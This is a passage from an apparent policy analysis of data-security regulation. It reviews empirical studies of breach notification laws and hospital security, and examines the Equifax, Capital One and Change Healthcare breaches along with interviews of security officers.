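Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether Home Depot lost sales after it disclosed in September 2014 that thieves had taken 56 million payment card numbers. They used debit card sales from one large bank at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. They compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, within three miles with 114 stores that did not, because angry customers could switch easily only in the first group. Sales at the stores near a Lowe's did not fall relative to the others.

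The sales estimate is imprecise, however, and its margin of error includes a fall of 15%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Home Depot is also a single retailer, and people can cancel a stolen card number much more easily than they can replace a medical history. But the result is consistent with Greenwood's explanation, and it raises doubts about any rule that relies on customers to punish a careless firm.

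### Which provisions may matter

Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that averaging over all notification laws hides differences between their provisions. He studied identity theft reports to the FTC since 2000 using a method called synthetic control. He compared reports made after a provision took effect in the states that adopted it with reports from a weighted mix of other states whose earlier reports had followed a similar path.

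| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify a state regulator | About 10% lower |
| Firms must give notice even if the data was encrypted | About 10% lower |
| Basic duty to notify customers, or a right to sue | About 3–5% lower |
| Firms must give notice even if they judge the risk of harm to be low | About 5% higher |

The effect of notifying a regulator fits Grindal's results, since firms seem to respond more when an official will learn of their failures. Thaw found that exempting encrypted data had steered security budgets towards encryption. If Kesari's encryption result is right, that exemption harms consumers, perhaps because firms neglect other defences or because thieves sometimes take the keys as well. Both explanations are guesses, since Kesari did not observe what firms spent.

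Identity theft reports are also an indirect measure of security. Many victims never report, and criminals get personal data in ways other than breaches. The 5% increase for low-risk breaches could come from more letters prompting more people to check their accounts and complain. Similarly, a regulator that learns of a breach early might help victims protect themselves without making any firm's systems safer.

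In the working paper *Fool Me Twice?* (2019), Buckman, Hashim and colleagues studied what organisations do after a first breach. They followed organisations that had a breach between 2005 and 2016 and tracked how each one's later breaches changed as its state's law changed. Provisions that made a breach more costly, such as a right for victims to sue, reduced later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the provision. Exemptions for paper records, encrypted data or low-risk breaches make the law milder.

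The average organisation had only 3.6 repeat breaches per 100 years of observation, so a 50% cut would prevent fewer than two over that period. The researchers assigned each breach to the state where it happened, although the law that applies depends on where the victims live. They defend this by noting that about 92% of the breaches were at small, medium-sized or local organisations, whose customers probably live nearby.

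Vaaler and Greenwood used the same source of breach data and found no effect, even for laws with a right to sue. One possible reason is that they counted breaches at all firms in a state, most of which had never had a breach and may have ignored the law. A firm that has just paid for letters, lawyers and credit monitoring knows what another breach would cost. This explanation would fit the theory that firms respond to losses they bear themselves, but it would also mean that the laws mostly influence firms that have already exposed somebody's data.

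### Whether the safeguards themselves work

When breaches don't fall after a rule takes effect, either the safeguards are useless or the rule didn't get firms to adopt them. Comparing firms directly doesn't show which is true. In raw data, firms with more safeguards tend to have more incidents, because firms often buy security after an attack and attackers prefer the large firms that buy the most.

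Gandal, Moore and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. They studied 993 firms that knew about security guidance the government had issued in 2017. The 384 firms that had fully implemented it had an average of 15.8 of the 20 safeguards on the survey's list, compared with 14.7 for the others. They treated full implementation as a sign that a firm had acted before the incidents in question, and used it to estimate the effect of the extra safeguards.

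For large firms that used cloud services and sold online, adopting all six basic measures cut the estimated chance of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%. The six include strong passwords, up-to-date software, two-factor authentication and encryption. For large cloud users generally, going from 13 safeguards to 18 cut the estimated chance from 81% to 58%.

These estimated effects are probably too large. They are based on a modest difference in incident rates, 42% for firms that fully implemented the guidance and 49% for the rest. The method attributes that whole gap to about one extra safeguard per firm, but a firm that follows a 140-page government document is likely to be careful in ways the survey did not ask about, such as training staff or limiting access. The survey also counted attacks that the firm stopped as incidents, and it left out health and finance.

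But the direction is plausible, and even a quarter of the estimated effect of the six basic measures would be about ten percentage points. A rule that got most firms to adopt those measures should therefore reduce breaches enough for a study like Grindal's to detect. The lack of such a reduction after HITECH and the Massachusetts law suggests that the rules changed firms' security measures much less than lawmakers hoped.

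## Which hospitals gained from security spending

National breach counts mix hospitals that built security into their daily work with hospitals that bought the software and left it alone. Several researchers have compared individual hospitals instead. The Security Rule applied to all of them, so any differences must come from how each hospital used the freedom the rule gave it or from other traits, such as size.

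### Sorting hospitals by their breach records

The most ambitious comparison, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), followed about 80% of US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, roughly 4,000 at the start and 5,900 at the end, and matched them with 938 breaches. It measured a hospital's security investment by counting how many of ten technologies the hospital had, including firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and iris scanners. The count leaves out how much the hospital spent, gives an iris scanner the same weight as a firewall, and doesn't show whether a tool ran across the whole hospital or in one department.

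Drawing on the idea of symbolic compliance, they suspected that technology helps only "substantive" adopters, which make it part of their routines, and does little for "symbolic" ones. No database records which hospitals adopt technology for show, so they used a statistical technique, a growth mixture model, to find the two groups:

1. They assumed that hospitals belong to one of two hidden groups, and that each group has its own curve for how the yearly chance of a breach changes over time.
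2. Software searched for the two curves that best fitted the breach records, and gave each hospital a probability of belonging to each group.
3. They then tested which traits, such as age or ownership, predicted the group.

Criminologists had earlier used a similar method to sort young men into groups with hardly any, a few or many convictions.

One of the two hospital curves stayed almost flat after 2006, and the other rose steeply. Angst and colleagues called the flat group substantive and the rising group symbolic. Hospitals in the rising group were more likely to be small, old, for-profit or faith-based, to belong to a small health system, and to be slow to take up new technology. The researchers had predicted all six of these traits. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic, but those were more often in the flat group.

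### More technology did not mean fewer breaches

Angst and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their introduction that security investments prevented breaches for substantive adopters only. They predicted that technology would reduce breaches in general and, over time, among substantive adopters, but they list both predictions as unsupported. Their published coefficients can be converted into the change in a hospital's odds of a breach for each additional security technology it had.

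| Group | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | About 46% higher | About 72% higher |
| Symbolic | About 11% lower (compatible with no effect) | About 43% higher |

If anything, additional technology looks worse in the substantive group. The groups differ because risk in the symbolic group rose for reasons that the number of technologies does not explain.

The technology almost certainly did not cause the extra breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals attract hackers by publicising new defences, or that buying them signals valuable data. To check whether hospitals were buying tools in response to breaches, they used one year's technologies to predict the next year's breaches and the reverse, and the results hardly changed. Size is a simpler explanation. A large hospital has more tools, but it also has more staff, and more devices and records to lose. The researchers used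 size to predict a hospital's group but did not adjust its chance of a breach for size.

Their conclusion that the benefits take at least a year to appear is also doubtful, because it depends on the substantive group's risk rising from 2005 to 2006 and then levelling off. Their main source of breaches began its list in 2005, and they have 9 breached hospitals for that year and 202 for 2006. The jump probably occurred because the list was just getting started. They report that leaving out 2005 made no meaningful difference to their models, but without 2005 the data can't show the early rise that their conclusion depends on.

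The main weakness is the label "symbolic", because nobody observed whether staff at these hospitals used the technology. The model sorted hospitals by their breach histories, so a finding that symbolic adopters had rising breaches is close to true by definition. The hospitals' traits are separate evidence, but they fit other explanations equally well. A small, old, for-profit hospital may sincerely intend to follow its security policy but have outdated systems and one overworked technician.

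The symbolic group must also be small. In the model, its chance of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's. Only 121 hospitals had a breach that year, so the group can't have contained many more than 320 of the 5,882 hospitals. The data include 1,218 for-profit hospitals in 2012, so most for-profit hospitals were in the substantive group. A regulator who treated the listed traits as warning signs would therefore mostly suspect hospitals in the substantive group.

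The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches may have created part of the pattern. When a health system had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in it, reasoning that most hospitals use a patient index shared across their system. One stolen laptop at a head office could therefore put a whole chain of similar hospitals into the rising group. Angst and colleagues found 515 breached hospitals between 2005 and 2010. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, who used the same databases but did not count this way, found 234.

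### Compliance helped the less organised hospitals

Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied whether hospitals that comply better with the law are also safer, using 243 hospitals. Compliance and breaches can affect each other, so they used simultaneous equations to estimate both effects together. They also separated hospitals by operational maturity, roughly how well established their security routines are.

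In the immature hospitals, better compliance significantly improved actual security, while breaches had no effect on compliance. In the mature hospitals, breaches hurt compliance, but compliance had no effect on security. Kwon and Johnson infer that mature hospitals are more likely to be motivated by security itself, and immature ones by the wish to comply. A plausible reason is that well-run hospitals already do more than the law requires. Telling them to analyse their risks changes little, whereas the same instruction may give a disorganised hospital its first reason to do so.

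This is the most encouraging result for flexible duties in the hospital studies, but it relies on hospitals' own perceptions of their compliance. *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011) shows how such data can be collected. In a December 2009 telephone survey, managers at 250 healthcare organisations rated their own compliance with HIPAA and related laws from one to seven. OCR's auditors, who rated most firms' risk analyses as inadequate, might have given lower marks.

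In that earlier paper, managers' ratings of compliance had no significant link with breaches. Organisations that audited themselves, for example by regularly reviewing how they shared patient data, rated their compliance with the two federal laws about 0.4 points higher but did not have significantly fewer breaches. Those with preventive security policies had fewer breaches, though they rated their compliance no higher. Auditing may mainly have made managers feel compliant. But nearly every organisation had preventive policies, so the result for those policies depends on the few organisations without them.

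The two papers can both be right. If compliance helps only the immature hospitals, an average over all hospitals could easily hide the effect. But the split by maturity deserves some caution, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other does not prove that the groups differ.

### Paying hospitals to analyse their risks

The federal government set aside nearly $40 billion to subsidize electronic records, according to *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021). To receive the money, a provider had to declare that it had reached "meaningful use" of the records, a set of criteria that included security. Individual professionals had to answer "yes" to having done or reviewed the risk analysis that the Security Rule already required, and to having corrected the deficiencies it found, according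 to *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a help page from the records software vendor SOAPware. The program therefore added a payment and a formal declaration to an existing duty.

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, tested whether hospitals that made the declaration then had fewer breaches. They could not simply compare them with the rest, because hospitals that are ready early probably differ from hospitals that aren't. Instead, they used propensity score matching to pair each declaring hospital with one that had not declared but, judging by its recorded traits, was about as likely to. They then applied difference-in-differences, the method Dinerman used on financial firms. If outside breaches fell from 6 to 4 at 100 declaring hospitals and rose from 6 to 7 at their 100 matches, the estimated effect would be three fewer breaches, because the declaring hospitals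 would have had 7 instead of 4 if they had followed their matches' trend.

The results varied by type of breach:

| Type of breach | Soon after the declaration | Later |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link | No link |

The fall in outside breaches looks like the result of a one-time effort. A hospital preparing its declaration would have analysed its risks and fixed what it found, leaving less to fix the following year. The later result means only that the first gain did not grow, not that it disappeared. The early rise in accidental breaches may come from staff learning new systems. It may also come from better detection, because electronic records, unlike paper ones, can log who opened each file.

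Matching and differencing remove much of the bias, but not all. If a hospital appointed a capable security chief and declared meaningful use in the same year, the estimated effect of the declaration would include the effect of the chief's work. Suitable comparison hospitals also became scarce, since 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals had certified records technology by 2015.

Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?*, studied hospitals that were pursuing meaningful use, whether or not they had declared it. Adopting electronic records tripled the risk of a breach, mostly through accidents. Pursuing meaningful use had no significant effect on the total number of breaches but raised the risk of accidental ones by 77%. These risks rose more at larger hospitals, and having more components of a records system did not necessarily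 increase them.

Taken with the 2018 study, this suggests that the program first exposed hospitals to new mistakes and only later helped them avoid some. It also complicates Grindal's finding that the HITECH Act had no visible effect on breaches. The law both funded electronic records and strengthened enforcement, so enforcement may have prevented some breaches while digitisation caused about as many new ones.

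### Security that outsiders can measure

A hospital's own account of its security and a list of the tools it has bought are both poor guides to its risk. Choi and Johnson instead used ratings from BitSight, a company that scores organisations on signs of security visible from outside, such as machines that have begun to send spam. Scores run from 250 to 900, with higher scores being safer. They studied 257 hospitals that had a breach between 2014 and 2019 and 331 similar hospitals that did not.

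The study compared each hospital with itself over time, so that fixed traits such as ownership or teaching status could not distort the result. Each extra rating point lowered the odds of a breach by 0.6%, which implies that a 100-point gain cuts the odds by almost half. Because breaches affect the rating, the study used only ratings from before each breach.

The size of the effect is uncertain. For badly rated hospitals, Choi and Johnson give yearly breach probabilities of 14% to 33% in their abstract and 38% to 49% in the text, and they deliberately chose a sample with many breached hospitals. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it fits the Israeli survey in the previous section, where basic measures appeared to reduce incidents. When researchers measure security itself, it does seem to protect hospitals. Hospitals also improved. Their average score was 21 points below that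 of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, in 2014, and 10 points below in 2019, a gap small enough to be chance.

### Small hospitals have fewer breaches

Small hospitals have fewer breaches than large ones in the reports that hospitals must file with OCR, although the profile of the symbolic group suggests that they protect data worse. *Hospital Risk of Data Breaches* (Bai, Jiang and Flasher, 2017) compared 141 acute care hospitals that had reported a large breach since 2009 with 2,852 that had not. The median breached hospital had 262 beds, and the median for the others was 134. Major teaching hospitals made up 37% of the breached group and 9% of the rest, so about one major teaching hospital in six had reported a large breach, compared with one in thirty of the other hospitals.

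Adjusting for several traits at once gives a similar result. In *Data Breach Locations, Types, and Associated Characteristics Among US Hospitals* (2018), which covers reports from 2009 to 2016, the odds of a large breach at hospitals with fewer than 100 beds were 0.3 times those at hospitals with 400 or more. Teaching hospitals had five times the odds of other types, and ownership made no difference. Angst and colleagues had advised weaker hospitals to benchmark themselves against large, teaching and non-profit ones. Those hospitals may have had a flatter trend, but the large and teaching ones also had more breaches.

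These figures are weak evidence of how carefully small hospitals work. By the study's definitions, a large hospital has at least four times as many beds as a small one, but only about 3.3 times the odds of a breach. If it has exactly four times as many, the small hospital's odds per bed are slightly higher. If the two have 50 and 500 beds, the small hospital's odds per bed are about three times as high. The estimate is imprecise, so the small hospital's true disadvantage per bed could be larger or zero.

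Whether the chance of a breach per hospital or per bed matters more to a patient depends on how much a breach exposes. In the rare attack that takes a whole database, the chance per hospital matters more, and a patient is safer at a small hospital. But the median hospital breach in Bai, Jiang and Flasher's data affected 1,847 people, a small fraction of the patients on a large hospital's files, so the comparison per bed is more relevant for a typical breach. Hospitals also report to the public list only breaches that affect at least 500 people, and a small hospital has fewer opportunities for a breach that large.

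Later work also found that busier hospitals are breached more often. Dolezel, Beauvais and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches*, analysed 1,032 US counties in 2022 and found that a heavy inpatient workload was the strongest predictor of a breach. The study used county averages, so it can't show which hospital in a county was at fault. They also noted that attacks on smaller hospitals and clinics were becoming more common.

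### What this means for lighter duties

Lawmakers usually justify asking less of small firms by saying that they pose less risk and can afford less. The hospital data partly support the first claim, since small hospitals are less likely to have a large breach. The data don't show that patients of small hospitals are safer, or suggest that these hospitals have learned to protect data without being required to.

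By contrast, Kwon and Johnson's 2013 result gives a reason to doubt lighter rules for small hospitals. If compliance improves security mainly at hospitals with weak routines, and if small hospitals more often have weak routines, then a lighter tier removes duties where they do the most good. The second condition is an assumption. In the model of Angst and colleagues, doubling a hospital's beds lowers its odds of being in the symbolic group by only about 28%, so size is at best a rough proxy for poor security habits. Kwon and Johnson also did not separate the effects of individual duties, so their study doesn't show whether it is wiser to excuse small firms from written plans and scheduled tests, as the Federal Trade Commission does, or from encryption as well, as New York does.

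Clinics are a larger gap in the evidence. These studies cover only or mostly hospitals, because the detailed data come from there. But hospitals accounted for only 257 of the 1,225 large breaches that health care providers reported to the government between October 2009 and the end of 2016. The rest happened at places such as physician practices, pharmacies and nursing homes, which nobody has compared in this way. Lawmakers who set a threshold for two-doctor clinics therefore have to extrapolate from hospitals with a hundred beds.

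Outside security ratings might be better than headcount for deciding which organisations need attention. A regulator could check thousands of organisations without requesting documents from them, then send auditors to those with the worst ratings. The method would work best for hospitals and large group practices. A clinic with four laptops and its records at an online provider has almost nothing visible from the internet, so a scan would mostly rate the provider.

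## What breach investigations and security officers report

Investigations of single breaches can sometimes show how a particular security gap stayed open and who inside the organisation knew about it, which statistics on hundreds of hospitals cannot. This is because regulators and legislators can demand internal documents and sworn testimony. The breaches at Equifax in 2017, Capital One in 2019 and Change Healthcare in 2024 were very large and left a useful public record. Together they exposed data on about 446 million people, a total that counts many people more than once.

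These cases are famous because they went badly. A forgotten server that no attacker finds never leads to a hearing. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, Witty (2024) told senators that his company, UnitedHealth Group, which owns Change, repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds. Nobody investigates those attempts. The cases can therefore show how a flexible duty goes wrong, but not how often.

A security gap can go unfixed because the law allowed it, because the firm broke the law, or because the firm broke its own policy. More than one of these can apply to the same breach, and each calls for a different remedy.

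### Equifax and the 48-hour patch

Equifax is a credit bureau that held data on more than 200 million Americans. In March 2017 the federal government's cyber experts warned it and other companies about a critical flaw in open-source software for building web applications. A free patch was already available. The FTC later alleged the following sequence:

1. On 9 March, Equifax's security team received the warning. It told more than 400 employees that whoever was responsible for the affected software should install the patch within 48 hours, the limit in the company's own policy.
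2. Nobody alerted the person responsible for the vulnerable part of a system, built in the 1980s, through which consumers disputed entries in their credit files.
3. Within a week, Equifax scanned its network for unpatched copies, but staff had not configured the scanner properly and it missed that system.
4. The flaw stayed open for more than four months, until the security team noticed suspicious traffic in late July.

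By then, attackers had moved from the disputes system into dozens of unrelated databases and found administrators' passwords in plain text. They took about 147 million names and dates of birth and 145 million Social Security numbers.

Equifax had decided to install the patch, which was free, but it had no accurate list of which systems ran which software, and no one checked that the patch had been installed everywhere. Unlike the hypothetical clinic, it was not leaving out a safeguard to save money.

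The Safeguards Rule in force in 2017, before the 2021 amendments, required firms to test their safeguards regularly but set no deadline for patches, so Equifax was free to choose its own and chose a demanding one. The rule also did not mention dividing a network into separate zones, which would have limited how far the attackers could move.

The FTC charged Equifax with violating the rule anyway, because it did not follow through on patches, configure its scans, divide its network or protect its passwords. Equifax settled, so no court tested the charge. The FTC's case on the patch looks strong, since a firm that fails to notice a problem for four months would struggle to claim that it tests its safeguards. On the undivided network, the FTC would have had to persuade a judge that a reasonable credit bureau needs to divide its network, the kind of dispute between experts that worried the court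 in the LabMD case.

Equifax's settlement of at least $575 million came to about $3.90 for each person affected. The company put $300 million into a fund for consumers, with up to $125 million more if that ran out. It also paid $175 million to the states and a $100 million penalty to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Under the order, each year Equifax must assess its risks and its board must certify that the company is complying. Slaughter (2019), then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had left serious flaws unpatched for months and had not heeded internal warnings. The order therefore requires Equifax to set up a system for hearing and addressing employees' security concerns.

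### Capital One's move to the cloud

The findings in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) against Capital One begin in about 2015, when the bank was preparing to move its computing to the cloud (servers run by an outside provider). The OCC found that Capital One had no effective process for assessing the risks before it moved, and that its network security controls, protection against data leaving its systems and handling of security alerts were weak. The order does not describe the bank's 2019 breach, which involved more than 106 million people, according to CIO Dive.

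On this account, the main missing safeguard was the analysis itself, which the Interagency Guidelines plainly required, so the firm broke the rule. The guidelines date from 2001, before banks could rent computing on this scale, but the OCC applied them to the cloud without amending them. A flexible duty has an advantage here, because a list of safeguards drawn up in 2001 would probably have left out most of what matters on a cloud server. The OCC also didn't have to prove that any particular tool was compulsory. The $80 million fine came to about 75 cents for each person affected. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

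The Capital One case is less encouraging about supervision. OCR's audits and Grindal's study of New York both suggested that flexible duties work better when firms expect someone to check. Capital One had an internal audit department, an audit committee, a board legally required to oversee the security program, and federal examiners. But according to the OCC, internal audit missed numerous weaknesses and did not effectively report those it found, and when it did raise certain concerns, the board failed to hold managers accountable.

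In a news release about the fine, the OCC (2020) added that the bank had not corrected its deficiencies in a timely manner, but gave it credit for its efforts to notify customers and remedy the problem. The remark about timing suggests that someone had pointed out the deficiencies earlier. Examiners may have done so, but their reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether supervision came too late or the bank responded slowly. The Federal Reserve issued its own order at the same time, giving the bank's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management.

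### Change Healthcare's unprotected portal

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between insurers and the doctors, hospitals and pharmacies that bill them. Estimates of its share of US medical claims range from just under 40% to about half. UnitedHealth bought it in 2022 for $13 billion, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024).

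On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen username and password to log in to a Change remote-access portal that had no multi-factor authentication. The Iowa Attorney General's *Petition*, filed in a lawsuit, alleges that the login belonged to a low-level customer support employee, whose details had appeared about a day earlier in an online chat group that advertises stolen credentials. From that basic account, the intruder broke into a server, created new accounts with administrator privileges and copied data for days. Nobody at Change noticed until 21 February, when ransomware locked the company's systems.

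UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but another group began leaking the data in April. Change eventually put the number of people affected at 192.7 million, more than half the US population.

The harm also spread to organisations that had done nothing wrong. After UnitedHealth shut down Change's systems, providers could not submit claims or receive payment. In an American Hospital Association survey of about 1,000 hospitals, which Iowa cites, 74% reported direct effects on patient care and 94% financial harm. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) describes one hospital whose income almost completely stopped and another that cashed in investments to keep operating. Some providers wrote off hundreds of thousands of dollars because insurers rejected the delayed claims as late. By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced providers more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free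 loans. None of the four factors in the Security Rule mentions how many other organisations depend on a firm.

The Security Rule requires an organisation to verify that anyone seeking access to electronic health information is who they claim to be, but leaves the method to the organisation. Change therefore did not break any explicit requirement by accepting a password alone. It did have to choose reasonable and appropriate measures, though, and it is hard to see how it could have defended this choice on any of the four factors. Change was large, it employed security specialists, multi-factor authentication is cheap, and the portal gave access to an enormous store of medical data.

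Witty acknowledged at his Senate hearing that UnitedHealth required multi-factor authentication across the company. Change's own specialists had published articles urging health care firms to take such precautions. When House committee members asked why this server lacked multi-factor authentication, Witty said the company was still investigating, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*. He said that Change was an older company whose technology UnitedHealth had been upgrading since the purchase.

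Former managers give a different account in a lawsuit by two shareholder groups, covered in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026). According to Claims Journal (2026), Change's former director of information services said that UnitedHealth's leaders knew about the weak security. The same witness described older businesses within Change that lacked multi-factor authentication, and said that management would not provide significant money to fix the problems. Claims Journal also reported that the former director of risk management said a rushed acquisition had left the company unaware of the risks. The allegations matter because a refusal to pay for security needs a different remedy from an oversight. However, they come from people whom the complaint identifies by job title, in a suit for damages, and no court has ruled on them.

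Officials have responded slowly. TechRadar's *The US government is now investigating the Change Healthcare cyberattack* reported that OCR had opened an investigation within weeks of the attack, but neither Change nor UnitedHealth is among the ten organisations whose payments OCR announced between January and October 2026. Nebraska sued in December 2024, and Iowa became the second state to do so in 2026, according to *Iowa hits Change Healthcare with suit over data breach, seeking heavy fines* (Swift, 2026). Private lawsuits are also under way in Minnesota. Iowa also complains that Change did not start writing to patients until late July 2024, about five months after it discovered the attack, and was still sending letters in October 2025. Witty had told senators that the review would take months, partly because the attack had damaged the files. UnitedHealth has called Iowa's suit "without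 merit", according to Paubox, a vendor of secure email.

### Matching the remedy to the gap

| Breach | Did the rule name the missing safeguard? | Did the firm break the rule? | Did it break its own policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | No; it set no patch deadline | The FTC alleged it; Equifax settled | Yes, by the FTC's account |
| Capital One | Yes; it required a risk assessment | Yes, by the OCC's findings | The OCC made no finding on this |
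| Change Healthcare | No; it left the method of checking identity open | Two states allege it; no court has decided | Yes, by its chief executive's account |

If a rule allows a gap, the lawmaker has to close it by naming the safeguard. Of these cases, Change Healthcare comes closest to a gap that the rule allowed. If the Security Rule had required multi-factor authentication for remote access, OCR would have needed to prove only that the portal lacked it. That would have made a penalty easier to prove, which should make managers more willing to spend money. The former managers say they were unwilling. But UnitedHealth had already imposed the same requirement on itself and still missed this portal, and nobody would have learned from a legal requirement that the portal existed. If Witty's account is right, UnitedHealth needed a list of every external login page and somebody to test each one.

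When a firm breaks a rule that already covers the problem, as the OCC found Capital One had, making the rule more detailed helps little. The remedy is earlier inspection and penalties for the managers or directors who ignored the findings.

Firms that break their own policies are harder to deal with because the policies themselves are often good. Outside checks can help. Attackers found Equifax's flaw from the internet, so a scan by a regulator or a security rating firm might have found it first. Penalties can also depend on whether a firm follows through. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) describes a case against subsidiaries of Perry Johnson, which transcribe medical records. Hackers got in with an employee's credentials, and the company, which did not use multi-factor authentication, lost data on more than 13 million people. It agreed to pay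 four states $300,000 and reform its security, and it will owe another $9.7 million if it does not make the changes. A similar penalty would have given someone at Equifax a reason to confirm the patch when the company's 48-hour deadline arrived.

State consumer law also lets an attorney general treat a firm's public claims as promises. Iowa and Nebraska both point to Change's statement that it stored health information in a way that "meets or exceeds" the HIPAA rules. The FTC used the same approach against Equifax, whose privacy policy had promised reasonable safeguards. But a firm can reduce its exposure by promising less. Iowa also argues that UnitedHealth's written policies prove it knew multi-factor authentication was necessary and consciously disregarded its obligations. A company with no such policy would be somewhat safer from that argument. Similarly, a firm in Coglianese and Lazer's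 model avoids planning because the plan might later force it to spend money.

The M.D. Anderson decision creates the opposite danger, because it found that a policy and some tools were enough to count as "a mechanism" for encryption. A court that applied the same reasoning to logins could count UnitedHealth's company-wide policy in the company's favour. The policy might therefore help UnitedHealth under federal law but hurt it under state law.

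A flexible duty is also supposed to demand more of large firms as well as less of small ones, but it did not work that way at Change. Witty told senators that Change's security was "very typical" of small and medium-sized health organisations, which is a poor defence for a company that handled about two in five claims. Nebraska's data law, like the Security Rule, adjusts the duty to a firm's size and resources, and the state stresses that UnitedHealth's revenue exceeds $370 billion. Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate hearing, wanted larger companies to meet tougher standards, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. Existing law arguably already demanded more of UnitedHealth, but it did not state how much more.

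### What security chiefs said about the rules

In 2008 and 2009, Thaw and his colleagues interviewed nine chief information security officers for two hours each. The officers' organisations had not recently suffered a famous breach, and included a health insurer, a pharmaceutical company, a financial services provider and a research university with a medical campus. The interviewers let the officers talk about whatever they found most relevant, and some discussed the same freedom that Change had.

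All the security officers from health and finance valued having a part, direct or indirect, in writing the flexible rules. They said that HIPAA's flexibility in particular let them concentrate on their organisations' most serious risks. One, at a large healthcare organisation, praised the health department for dropping "exact methods of user authentication" from its draft. Criminals used that gap to enter Change Healthcare about fifteen years later. Keeping the 1998 draft would not have helped, because it would have accepted a password on its own. Only a later amendment could have required multi-factor authentication.

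Thaw found that the flexible rules gave technical staff more influence. His explanation is that a manager in a strict hierarchy must be able to recognise and correct a subordinate's mistakes. Few senior executives can do that with a risk analysis, so a duty to take "reasonable" measures forces them to rely on their specialists. A duty to encrypt every laptop doesn't require this reliance, because anyone can check a list of laptops.

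Breach notification laws pushed organizations toward encryption. Five of the nine security officers Thaw interviewed raised these laws without prompting, and one described encrypting 40,000 laptops very quickly. Thaw attributes this to the laws' exemption for encrypted data. A healthcare officer who had been building a team to stop network attacks told him that security investment had moved to encryption, and complained that little thought now went into whether anyone used the data being encrypted.

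Encryption of this kind protects a lost laptop but doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a valid password, as happened at Change, because the system then decrypts the files as it would for any employee. Thaw adds that the laws were loose about what counted as encryption. A laptop whose files used an old version of Microsoft Office's protection would probably have qualified, though an attacker could easily break it. The national figures fit his account, since thefts fell sharply while hacking rose. The officers' complaint is only a partial case against fixed rules, because the encrypted laptops were a real improvement and a notification law that rewarded two or three safeguards would have distorted budgets less.

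The officers' other complaint was about the word "reasonable". It gave them discretion over how to spend their budgets but no help in getting larger ones. Thaw explains how this can turn into a race to the bottom:

1. Regulators choose to pursue the most obvious failures, such as the retailer TJX, whose name the officers used as shorthand for bad security.
2. A firm with mediocre security sees no comparable firm in trouble.
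3. Its security chief cannot show senior managers that the law requires anything better, so the money goes elsewhere.
4. Other firms reason in the same way, which leaves plenty of obvious failures for regulators to pursue.

He suggests that regulators refer to published technical standards that experts keep up to date, which would give a security chief something to cite without fixing the details in law.

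The three breaches support the complaint about money better than the claim about influence. Equifax had internal warnings, Capital One's auditors raised concerns, and Change's own experts had published relevant advice. In each firm, someone with technical knowledge apparently saw at least part of the problem but lacked the power to get it fixed. This is also evidence against the idea that firms this large fail mainly because they don't know what to do. Thaw's officers might answer that these firms are exceptions, and nine interviews and three breaches are too few to show which is more typical.

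### Privacy officers, engineers and small firms

Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews with chief privacy officers resemble Thaw's, and their subjects were just as positive about having discretion. Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that vagueness could be useful because the FTC might object to almost anything it considered unfair, so companies had to think ahead instead of following a checklist. That contradicts what the security officers said about the word "reasonable", but the two groups may have faced different tasks. A privacy officer who wants the company to drop a risky new product gains from uncertainty about what the FTC will do, while a security officer who wants $2 million for new equipment has to show that the money buys compliance.

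The two projects are not independent evidence, since Mulligan advised Thaw on the doctoral research behind his article. A more serious weakness is that neither project checked what interviewees said against their firms' systems, and people who run a program have good reason to describe it as thoughtful and influential. In 2023, for example, Change's security managers would probably have given an interviewer sound advice about multi-factor authentication, but that would not have shown whether the company's systems used it.

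Waldman tested part of this by interviewing engineers, whom the privacy officers' principles seldom reached. They tended to think of privacy narrowly, often as little more than encryption or a notice to users. His engineers are not a random sample either, and privacy in product design differs from patching servers. But the FTC described the same pattern at Equifax, where the people at the top had a sound policy that never reached the person who ran the vulnerable system. Waldman's evidence therefore deserves more weight than the officers' accounts on whether a policy reaches daily work. The officers are better witnesses to what influences budgets, since they have to ask for them.

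Nearly all of this evidence leaves out small firms. Thaw recruited only from large organisations, and Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation in their field, whom a two-doctor clinic does not employ. Such a clinic has no security team that a vague rule could empower and no audit department whose warnings could be ignored. Its doctors decide whether to pay for a safeguard and also live with the result, so warnings cannot get lost on the way to a board. The more likely problem is that nobody gives a warning. The best evidence about small firms is still what OCR's auditors found in their files.

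## Why regulators moved towards fixed requirements

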